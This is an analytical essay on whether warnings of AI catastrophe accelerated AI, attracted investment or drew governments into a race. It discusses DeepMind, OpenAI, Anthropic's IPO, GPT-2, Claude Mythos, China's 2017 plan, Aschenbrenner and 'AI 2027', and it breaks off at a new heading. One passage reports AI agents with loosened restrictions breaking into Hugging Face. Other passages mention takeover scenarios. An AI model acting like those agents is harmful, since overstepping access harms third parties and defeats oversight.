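The project gave these answers weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent. The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 17. More than two-thirds of this comes from the 25-month figure, although the project thought the average trend a poor guide to when the most expensive models would appear.

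The same project guessed that knowledge of GPT-3 had sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. This is closer to what a critic of the warnings needs, but it is an estimate of the effect of GPT-3, not of the warnings that may have helped to create OpenAI. If there was an even chance that, without the warnings, OpenAI would not have existed and nobody else would have done the same work, the warnings' expected effect through GPT-3 would be a speedup of three months. Nobody knows the real chance, and the calculation leaves out DeepMind's own contribution and everything after 2020.

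Larger estimates come from online arguments among people who worry about AI. One participant put the whole speed-up at around five years. Another thought a system like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later without OpenAI, but admitted to "just eyeballing" the figure. Someone else argued that even a ten-year head start from the early companies would have brought AGI forward by less than four years, because anyone starting later would have had much faster chips and caught up quickly. These are guesses, some of them from people who were angry about what had happened.

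The guesses of a several-year delay don't necessarily contradict Pichai's figure of a few months. Pichai was imagining a world in which OpenAI held back one product, but GPT-3 and a decade of competition had still happened. Someone who imagines that none of those events happened, from the first investment in DeepMind onwards, should expect a longer delay.

### Three alternative histories

In the first of three alternative histories, there are no AGI companies. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu would still have competed for researchers, and Google would still have wanted better translations. Large general-purpose models would have appeared once an ordinary research budget could pay for them. Scaling would then have been late and rapid, as in *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*. The first chatbots could have been delayed by many years and AGI by only a few, leaving less time between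 them to study the dangers. This history is the least likely of the three because Hassabis and Legg would have had to give up an ambition that they didn't get from the warnings.

It is easier to imagine the same companies starting later. This scenario fits DeepMind well, because Hassabis had a plan and lacked only money, which became much easier to find after 2012. If DeepMind had been founded in 2013, it would have lost some of its lead over Google Brain, and the wider industry would hardly have noticed until the company produced something like its Go program.

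The case of OpenAI better supports the view that, without the warnings, different companies would have led the race and cared less about safety. Without Musk's fear and money, Altman or someone like him might have raised funds for an ordinary profit-seeking company, perhaps a year or two later. The warnings would then have had a modest effect on when the race started and a larger one on what sort of people led it.

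### Were the founders better than the alternatives?

Some people defend the early writers by arguing that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that it was better for it to come from people who had thought about extinction than from a trading firm or an advertising business that had not. This defense holds only if the warnings influenced the leading laboratories. Critics who blame the warnings for those laboratories should likewise give the warnings some credit for the safety research done there.

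DeepMind's early safety work counts in favour of the defence, since few computer scientists then thought the subject respectable. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online service but didn't release the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Meta, whose founders weren't motivated by worries about AI danger, open-sourced an equally good model in May 2022, according to Rethink Priorities. A developer that has given away its weights can't take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous. But keeping the weights also let OpenAI charge for a model that nobody else had, so its secrecy is weak evidence of caution.

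ChatGPT is the strongest evidence against the claim that the race would have started anyway. In 2022 Google was holding its chatbot back when OpenAI, which was founded to benefit humanity, released ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE (2022) described Google's executives as publicly cautious about introducing new AI features. They may have been protecting Google's reputation and search profits, not thinking about extinction, but their caution would still have delayed a public release. Google is an imperfect example of a company without safety-minded founders, though, because it had owned DeepMind for almost nine years. Some of its caution could have come from DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg.

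Anthropic acted more as the defence predicts when it held back Claude in 2022. That probably delayed the rush by about half a year, until OpenAI, whose founders had read many of the same warnings, released ChatGPT.

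## Do warnings of catastrophe bring money to AI companies?

Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the biggest initial public offering (IPO) in history, four years after the company held back the first version of Claude. It raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported.

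Some critics argue that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies raise money. If so, a warning could speed up AI even if it inspired no new founders, because existing companies would have more to spend on chips and engineers.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In criti-hype, a salesman claims that his product will transform society, and a critic believes him and objects to the transformation. The critic gets an alarming subject to write about, and his criticism helps the salesman because it looks like independent confirmation that the product works.

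*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, gives the example of the American senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. A rule written to address that fear would not help a job applicant whose emotions the software had misread.

The people Vinsel criticized included academics who sold nothing but books. According to UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, he used Shoshana Zuboff, who writes about surveillance by technology companies, as an example because she often repeated their marketing uncritically. The same article applied his term to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, arguing that its signatories had mistaken a text generator for a step towards AGI.

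Whether a warning is criti-hype therefore depends on what the technology can do. Someone who says that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city isn't hyping the bomb. Richard Seymour spends much of his Jacobin article arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), which summarises his argument, he says that OpenAI had loosened its agents' restrictions for a test, and that when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they were doing what OpenAI had set them up to do, not rebelling. That may be right, but the agents still broke into another company, so the argument about goals doesn't show that claims about their abilities were inflated.

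### Two versions of the sales-pitch argument

People who call warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch may mean that companies warn in order to sell, or that warnings help sell AI whatever the speaker intends. An executive's cynical warning could frighten customers away, and a researcher's sincere one could bring her employer money she never meant to raise, so evidence about motives can't settle whether warnings raise money.

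Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, comes closest to arguing that the companies deliberately use warnings of catastrophe to attract money. In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, April 2026), she called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She pointed out that Anthropic was preparing for its IPO and that OpenAI probably wanted to distract people from its spending and management problems. But large companies nearly always have some reason to want attention, so almost any warning would look well timed.

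Critics had already accused Musk of warning about AI to increase sales, and a related accusation was that he was trying to win the technical race. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) replied in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* that he had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the second accusation. But the donation doesn't show that his later warnings had no commercial purpose, since he co-founded OpenAI in the same year he made it.

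Seymour mostly argues that warnings help companies whatever the motive. He doesn't doubt the good faith of Jacob Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thinks their belief is useful to the company because it gives conscientious people a reason to build AI before less scrupulous people do. He writes, "The risk is the justification." Anthropic itself makes this argument for being a careful company, but Seymour doesn't accept it.

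Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues more explicitly in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that doomsday talk helps to sell AI, "intentional or not". He says that very valuable companies need very powerful technologies to sell, and jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely answer a few work emails. This is a bad inference, since a virus can kill millions of people and can't answer emails, but buyers might still make it.

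Serazio's own research complicates his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials offered help with tasks such as organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. The companies don't seem to think that warnings of extinction make good advertising. He could reply that the commercials are for users, and that warnings impress investors.

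But investors hear other arguments for AI too. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), says that AI companies promise investors a machine that can do your job, so that your boss will fire you, keep half of your salary and give the other half to the AI company. That promise can attract investors who aren't thinking about human extinction. Anthropic also promoted its technology's power directly. *The Gospel According to Anthropic*, a hostile reading of the prospectus in The Nation, quotes the company predicting that AI will transform every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised an investment fund after publishing forecasts of superintelligence that stressed both its power and its dangers. Even his investors could have been responding to either.

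The science writer Philip Ball argues more broadly in Prospect that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that "boosters" and "doomers" alike proclaim AI's awesome power. He says journalists assume that the people who make the technology must know best, and pay little attention to critics such as the linguist Emily Bender. If he is right, warnings raise the standing of AI companies, which probably benefits them, but he doesn't connect this to any particular investment.

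In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) proposes that uncertainty about AGI's dangers, as well as its benefits, keeps investors interested. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future. A company that promises better insulin may struggle to recover if it fails to deliver, but nobody can show today that AGI won't eventually transform the world. The paper draws on statements by leading figures in AGI and doesn't compare investment with and without the warnings, so it explains how warnings could sustain investment without showing that they do.

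Some replies to the sales-pitch argument address only motives. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* objects that Doctorow starts from real financial misconduct and wrongly concludes that catastrophic risk is a marketing ploy. In the CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei insisted that his concerns were genuine and that people could already verify some of what he said. Even if both replies are correct, the warnings could still bring in money.

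Amodei has also suggested that he sees talking about AI's benefits, not its risks, as salesmanship. In 2024 he explained why he had said more about the risks. According to The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?*, he wrote that it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", Wall Street slang for promoting one's own investments. The explanation flatters him, but his competitors do promote AI mainly by talking about what it can do for people.

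### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. The model could continue a prompt plausibly for several paragraphs. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

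None of those dangers was human extinction. Newspapers turned the announcement into a story about an AI that was "too dangerous" to release, and people have remembered it that way. GPT-2 is therefore an imperfect test of what warnings of catastrophe do.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. In August, two graduate students also published their own copy of the full model, which they had made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By November, researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused it.

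Outsiders confirmed that GPT-2 could write convincingly, but the feared harm didn't appear. Olson says nothing happened after the release except that people became more intrigued by what OpenAI was building. The caution could still have been sincere. OpenAI had delayed the full release partly to see how people used the smaller versions, and a delay can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small.

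The intrigue may have helped OpenAI commercially, but the company had no product on sale in 2019 and no publicly traded shares, so any effect would not appear in sales or share prices. The best candidate for an effect is the $1 billion that Microsoft invested that July, five months after the announcement.

An internal email, made public years later in a US antitrust case against Google, gives a different reason for Microsoft's interest. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become very worried about Google's lead in training large models. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce one of Google's language models because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Scott would have had this worry even if OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full at once. The email is only one executive's view, and the published copy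 is heavily redacted, but it is better evidence of why Microsoft invested than the order of events is.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release. In April 2026 his own company, Anthropic, announced a more serious restriction. It said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws in many operating systems, browsers and other programs, including "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could find and repair weaknesses first.

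Olson found the company's evidence unsettling, but she also noticed the slick video that came with it. She thought that without access to the model, it was hard to judge how much of the warning was scaremongering. Willison, who had no stake in the company, wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

Outside tests supported the claim that Mythos was unusually capable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one would probably have been harder to attack. METR, a research organisation that compares AI with skilled people, estimated that an early version could complete half of the tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. METR's tests could not measure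 much beyond that.

These results make it difficult to dismiss the announcement as hype. They also make it difficult to tell how the warning affected Anthropic, because investors might have been impressed by what Mythos could do rather than by the warning. The restriction cost the company sales to everyone it turned away, but gave it an early chance to work with some of the largest potential customers.

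Anthropic had no traded shares in April either. The shares of several listed cybersecurity companies fell in late March, after a draft describing Mythos leaked. Investors seem to have thought that the model could damage those businesses. But the draft described both what Mythos could do and why it was dangerous, so even this quick reaction doesn't show which of the two investors were responding to.

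Anthropic was already growing very fast. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier, but the announcement came halfway through that period. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributed the growth particularly to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

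The company's valuation did not obviously grow faster after Mythos either. Investors valued it at about $61 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, before they had heard of Mythos, an average rise of roughly 18 per cent a month. Over the next nine months it rose by roughly 16 or 17 per cent a month, to about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price. Perhaps growth would have slowed further without Mythos, since large companies find it harder to keep growing at the same rate.

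### The 2023 pause letter came after ChatGPT

People who think that warnings attract investment often point to 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, AI leaders signed a statement about extinction, and investors put large sums into the industry. An editorial in *Nature* that year claimed that doomsday talk encouraged investment and fuelled competition between nations.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the claim that warnings of catastrophe bring money to AI companies. They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that talk of existential risk caused this, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation because it could have both attracted the money and alarmed people.

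The dates support them. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost four months before the pause letter, Google declared its "code red" within weeks of the release, and Microsoft announced a further investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI in January. The rush was well under way when the letter appeared. According to the AI Index, the Stanford report that supplied the funding figure, total private investment in AI fell that year. So investors were moving money towards the sort of product ChatGPT had made famous, rather than simply putting more into all of AI.

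Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, so he has an interest in clearing it of blame, but anyone can check the dates. The dates don't rule out a small additional effect, because the letter was about the same kind of model that investors were funding, and we can't tell from a yearly total who would have invested without the letter.

### How one could find out

The obvious method is an event study, in which researchers measure how prices move just after some news and subtract the movement they expected anyway. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) used this method in *Generative AI and Firm Values* to compare American companies whose workers did many tasks that generative AI could help with and companies whose workers did few. In the period after ChatGPT's release, the first group's shares gained about 0.4 percentage points more per day. OpenAI did not launch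 ChatGPT with a warning of catastrophe, so this result doesn't show how investors respond to such warnings.

There appears to be no published event study that isolates the effect of warnings on the value or funding of AI companies. Such a study would be hard to do well. Suppose an AI company's share price typically moves by 2 per cent a day for unrelated reasons, and a warning adds 0.5 per cent. A researcher could learn almost nothing about the effect from one warning. Averaging over 64 separate warnings would reduce the random error to 2/√64, or 0.25 per cent, which is just small enough to detect the effect. Yet for a company worth $1.5 trillion, 0.5 per cent is $7.5 billion, so a commercially important effect could go unnoticed.

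The researcher would also need warnings that contained no news about capability. Coxon's thread comes fairly close, because he described no new model, but he told readers that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is a claim about how fast the technology is advancing.

Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment. They could show one group of investors a demonstration of a model, a second group a warning about it, a third group both and a fourth group neither, and then ask each investor how much they would invest. If the warning raised offers only among investors who hadn't seen the demonstration, they would be treating it as a sign that the technology was powerful. Warnings would then have mattered more to DeepMind in 2010, when there was little to demonstrate, than to Anthropic in 2026. No one seems to have run such an experiment or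 surveyed investors about whether talk of extinction changed what they paid.

The nearest experimental evidence is much older. Olson cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. In the best-known study, American soldiers heard radio talks arguing that the war with Japan would be long, and some of the talks included opposing points. This could explain why an executive who mentions risks sounds trustworthy. But the studies fall far short of showing that people invest more in a product because its maker says it might kill them.

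### Why investors bought Anthropic's shares

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell before its IPO. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers considered a valuation of up to $2 trillion fair in early October 2026. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered the figure to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The buyers began discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion when an index of large Nasdaq companies fell by 6.4 per cent on 5 November.

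After early October, the estimates fell in response to financial accounts and share prices, even though the warnings continued. That November, Paul Christiano told an audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). A supporter of the sales-pitch argument could say that the high estimate in early October followed September's alarm about Coxon. But if the warnings were pushing the value up, ordinary financial news outweighed them.

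Anthropic set a price of $83 a share, above its original range of $70 to $78, and the shares ended their first day at $97.17. Some buyers had reasons unrelated to what Amodei had said about extinction. An analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggested that some didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. The same article cites an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Several investors in the private sale, including Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, also supplied Anthropic with computing infrastructure.

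The prospectus is also weak evidence that the warnings are a sales pitch. Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX had devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But American law requires companies selling shares to disclose what could go wrong, and investors may sue over an important omission. Anthropic also described the danger as bad for shareholders, warning that a serious accident involving any company's advanced AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic's business.

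The Business Times suggests that people bought anyway because they will make money if the fears are exaggerated, and nothing will matter if the fears are correct. The imaginary investor reasoned similarly when he thought a rival was certain to build AGI, and a small shareholder has even less power to prevent a catastrophe. This explains why a warning might fail to deter investors, but it doesn't show that warnings attract them.

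### What warnings cost the companies

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that the warnings drive money away. On the podcast *No Priors*, in an episode released in January 2026, he complained that about 90 per cent of what people heard about AI was pessimism and talk of the end of the world, and that this was scaring them out of investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He gave no figures for the lost investment, and Nvidia's sales of AI chips were growing rapidly, so his complaint is no better as a measurement than the argument that warnings attract money. Still, it would be odd for the head of the industry's leading chip supplier to object to warnings if they reliably brought money in.

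Warnings could also help one company and hurt the rest. A bank choosing between AI systems might prefer the company that talks most about safety, while public fear affects every AI company. That would fit The New Republic's observation that Amodei's warnings annoyed his rivals more as Anthropic pulled ahead. In that case, some of the money a warning brought to Anthropic would have come from its competitors, and that money would not have sped up the industry as a whole.

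Investors did worry about public opinion. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported nervousness about growing hostility to AI and a possible crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027. The New Republic describes markets falling after midterm elections in which voters rejected AI data centres. Warnings of extinction may have contributed to this hostility, but people also object to AI for reasons that don't depend on superintelligence, such as its effects on jobs. The warnings probably don't account for all of the hostility or all of the investment.

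In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch says he thinks warnings have protected AI companies from regulation. Kayser-Bril points out that in early 2023 European politicians were negotiating rules on present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the AI leaders' statement about extinction and praising voluntary rules for the industry, and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. If the warnings caused this change, they could have saved companies a great deal of money even if they attracted no investors. But Kayser-Bril infers the cause mainly from the order of events, and von der Leyen had other reasons to want lighter rules, including the fear that Europe would fall behind the United States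 and China.

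## Have warnings drawn governments into the race?

Governments can speed up AI in ways that investors can't. They can spend public money on research, relax safety rules, approve data centres faster and cut off another country's supply of chips. If warnings have convinced officials that AI is too powerful to leave to a rival, that could easily matter more than any effect the warnings had on share prices.

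Officials could also reach that conclusion simply from being told that their country is in a race it has to win. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of such talk as well as those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which drew on their work, argued that talk of a race makes people see AI research as a fierce competition instead of a cooperative project, and so treat ethical considerations as obstacles.

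Talk of a race can also produce a real one. Suppose each of two governments will start a crash programme if it thinks the chance that the other has one is above 40 per cent, and each puts the chance at 20 per cent. Neither acts. Then a commission in one country wrongly announces that the other is racing. The commission's own government raises its estimate to 50 per cent and starts a programme. The other government notices and does the same, so a year later the commission's claim is true. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a collection of Cambridge essays worried that the power of race framing lay less in its accuracy than in its ability to fulfil itself.

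When Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper in November 2017, they accepted that talk of a race partly described what was already happening. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. So officials could adopt race framing without any warning about AI danger. They might do so after reading that superintelligence will decide the future, but also after seeing an impressive foreign program or reading a rival's plans.

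### China's 2017 plan

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race to China began with this plan.

One explanation for the plan is that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, shocked the Chinese leadership. It beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, two months before the plan appeared. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee's defeat had made a profound impression on politicians. If they were right, officials were responding to a demonstrated capability rather than to warnings. The early writers on AI risk may still deserve a little of the blame, because their conference helped DeepMind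 find its first investor.

Another explanation is that China was responding to the United States. In October 2016, the White House published a report on the future of AI, along with a research strategy showing that Chinese scientists were publishing more papers on deep learning than Americans were. In the main report, the White House considered fears of superintelligence but concluded that they should have little effect on current policy, so a Chinese official who took the report as a model would have been following a rival that had already set the warnings aside.

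The plan also continued an existing industrial policy. China's "Internet Plus" programme had listed AI among its priorities in July 2015, eight months before Lee's defeat, and several ministries had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016. The 2017 plan set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030. It mentioned dangers such as lost jobs and invasions of privacy, but treated them as problems to manage while the industry grew.

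These explanations are compatible. Industrial policy explains why China would have had some plan for AI, and AlphaGo and the American reports could explain why the plan became so ambitious so soon. There is no good evidence that a warning of catastrophe influenced the plan, though the State Council doesn't publish its deliberations.

Judging by its later documents, China's government doesn't seem to think AGI will decide the future either. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted move to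 centralise computing power, which a serious state AGI project would need.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, at least in public, but they think it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it already has. Some evidence suggests that China is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI. Also, a secret state project would not appear in a published plan.

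### How Washington came to see a race

American officials and companies reacted to China's plan almost at once. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause the United States to fall behind Chinese competitors. By April 2019 the White House had launched an American AI Initiative and the Pentagon had its own AI strategy. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) observed that Vladimir Putin's view that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world" was now common among governments worldwide. In 2021 a national commission on AI, under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending because of China's plans and progress.

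These officials cited a rival as their reason, not a warning of extinction. But talk of a race didn't always persuade officials. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

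People who worried about extinction gained some influence under President Biden. In October 2022 his administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the policy to a handful of people, including Jason Matheny, a former researcher on existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, several senior officials grew concerned about AGI, and three ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom used that last phrase in *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy, which had funded two of the research centres that helped shape this thinking, is also Transformer's main funder.

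This is the best evidence that early writing on AI risk reached a government and affected what it did. But the officials seem to have taken up mainly the part about advantage. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that in private conversations the officials always returned to China, and that they planned each step to stop it "beating us to the AI punch". The officials spoke anonymously, though, and officials defending a policy on China would naturally talk about China. It is unclear whether the chip restrictions accelerated AI. They were meant to slow China, but they may also have convinced it that it was in a contest and needed to make its own chips.

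President Trump's administration kept framing AI as a race even though several of his advisers rejected the belief that AGI was imminent. One, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. To that end, the administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 proposed removing regulations, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the military. Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that his government wasn't consistently racing.

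Scott Alexander had objected to this combination of views in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He pointed out that nobody "won" electricity or the motor car, because every developed country ended up with both. A country two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI, unless some system crossed a threshold and rapidly improved itself beyond anyone's reach. Such a system would also be very hard to control. Alexander therefore thought that people who call AI an ordinary technology have no reason to care so much about winning, and that people who think winning is essential ought to be very worried about safety.

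He may have underestimated how much an ordinary lead can be worth in trade or war, but his argument helps to explain why officials could want a race while dismissing the warnings. They also used the race to argue against regulation at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America would beat China by outrunning it in innovation, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had used the race to argue against acting on a warning, telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

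### Aschenbrenner's call for a state project

In "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner warned that superintelligence might escape human control, but also argued that the free world's survival depended on getting it before the Chinese Communist Party. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he compared letting a start-up develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb, and predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

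The project Aschenbrenner had in mind might stop short of literal nationalisation. The leading laboratories could "voluntarily" merge, or work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, while Congress spent trillions on chips and power. He favoured such a project because he didn't think private companies could stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and he didn't want an individual chief executive in charge of what would be a weapon. He also thought competing companies would rush past safety problems, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to solve them.

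He wrote that his main claim was a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also called the project "the only sane one" of the available options. Rendall and colleagues think he assumed too much, because China might start a war rather than let the United States win, an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and the government might not use its lead for safety at all. His claim that AGI would arrive by 2027 rests on assumptions that Kannegieter (2024) questioned in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in Lawfare.

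Aschenbrenner didn't expect essays like his to move the government. He thought officials would act when they saw "genuinely terrifying demonstrations", such as AI hacking critical systems, or discovered that Chinese spies had infiltrated AI labs. He compared this to early 2020, when American leaders dismissed the danger of Covid for weeks and then shut down the country.

In September 2024, three months after publishing the *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund with the same name. ForkLog reports that its early backers included Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, and that the minimum investment was $25 million. The fund had $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), and more than $20 billion when Hedgeweek published *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*.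 Fortune (2026) described the fund as betting more on electricity and computing capacity than on the companies that build models, with Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell maker, as its largest holding. By late July 2026 it had reached $45 billion. Fortune then reported that the fund had borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of capital, and that Aschenbrenner had spent the week of his wedding trying to save the fund after some memory-chip shares fell by 30 per cent.

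He therefore had a large financial interest in the power stations and data centres he had urged America to build. The fund came after the essays, so it doesn't prove that he wrote them to make money. It is unclear how much the fund sped up AI. When the fund buys shares on the stock market, the money goes to the seller, and the company benefits only if a higher share price makes it easier to raise capital.

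### The "Manhattan Project" recommendation

In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on how to run such a programme, says people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream. He may well have influenced the commission, but the order of events doesn't show that he did. Commissioner Jacob Helberg gave Reuters a different reason at the time, saying that China was racing towards AGI and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. Helberg was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI to the military.

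The commission only advises Congress, and the government didn't start the programme it described. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI. Aschenbrenner's timetable gives the government until 2028 to start an AGI project, so his forecast could still prove right.

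### A vice president reads "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, is a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, including Alexander. In it, AI systems take over AI research, and American leaders feel they have to continue "or they will catastrophically lose to China", as Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes it. In one of the scenario's two endings, the Americans race on and the AI eventually exterminates humanity. In the other, they slow down, solve the safety problems, and get a benevolent superintelligence while staying ahead of China.

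In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read the paper and was worried about the subject. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be enslaved to Chinese AI.

This evidence is unusually direct, because a named official had read a particular warning and then explained why he might not act on it. But his fear of losing probably didn't come from the warning. At a summit in Paris that February, two months before "AI 2027" appeared, Vance had said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". If the scenario changed his mind at all, it may have made him more worried about the danger without making him less worried about China.

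### Did the warnings make the Pentagon covet AI?

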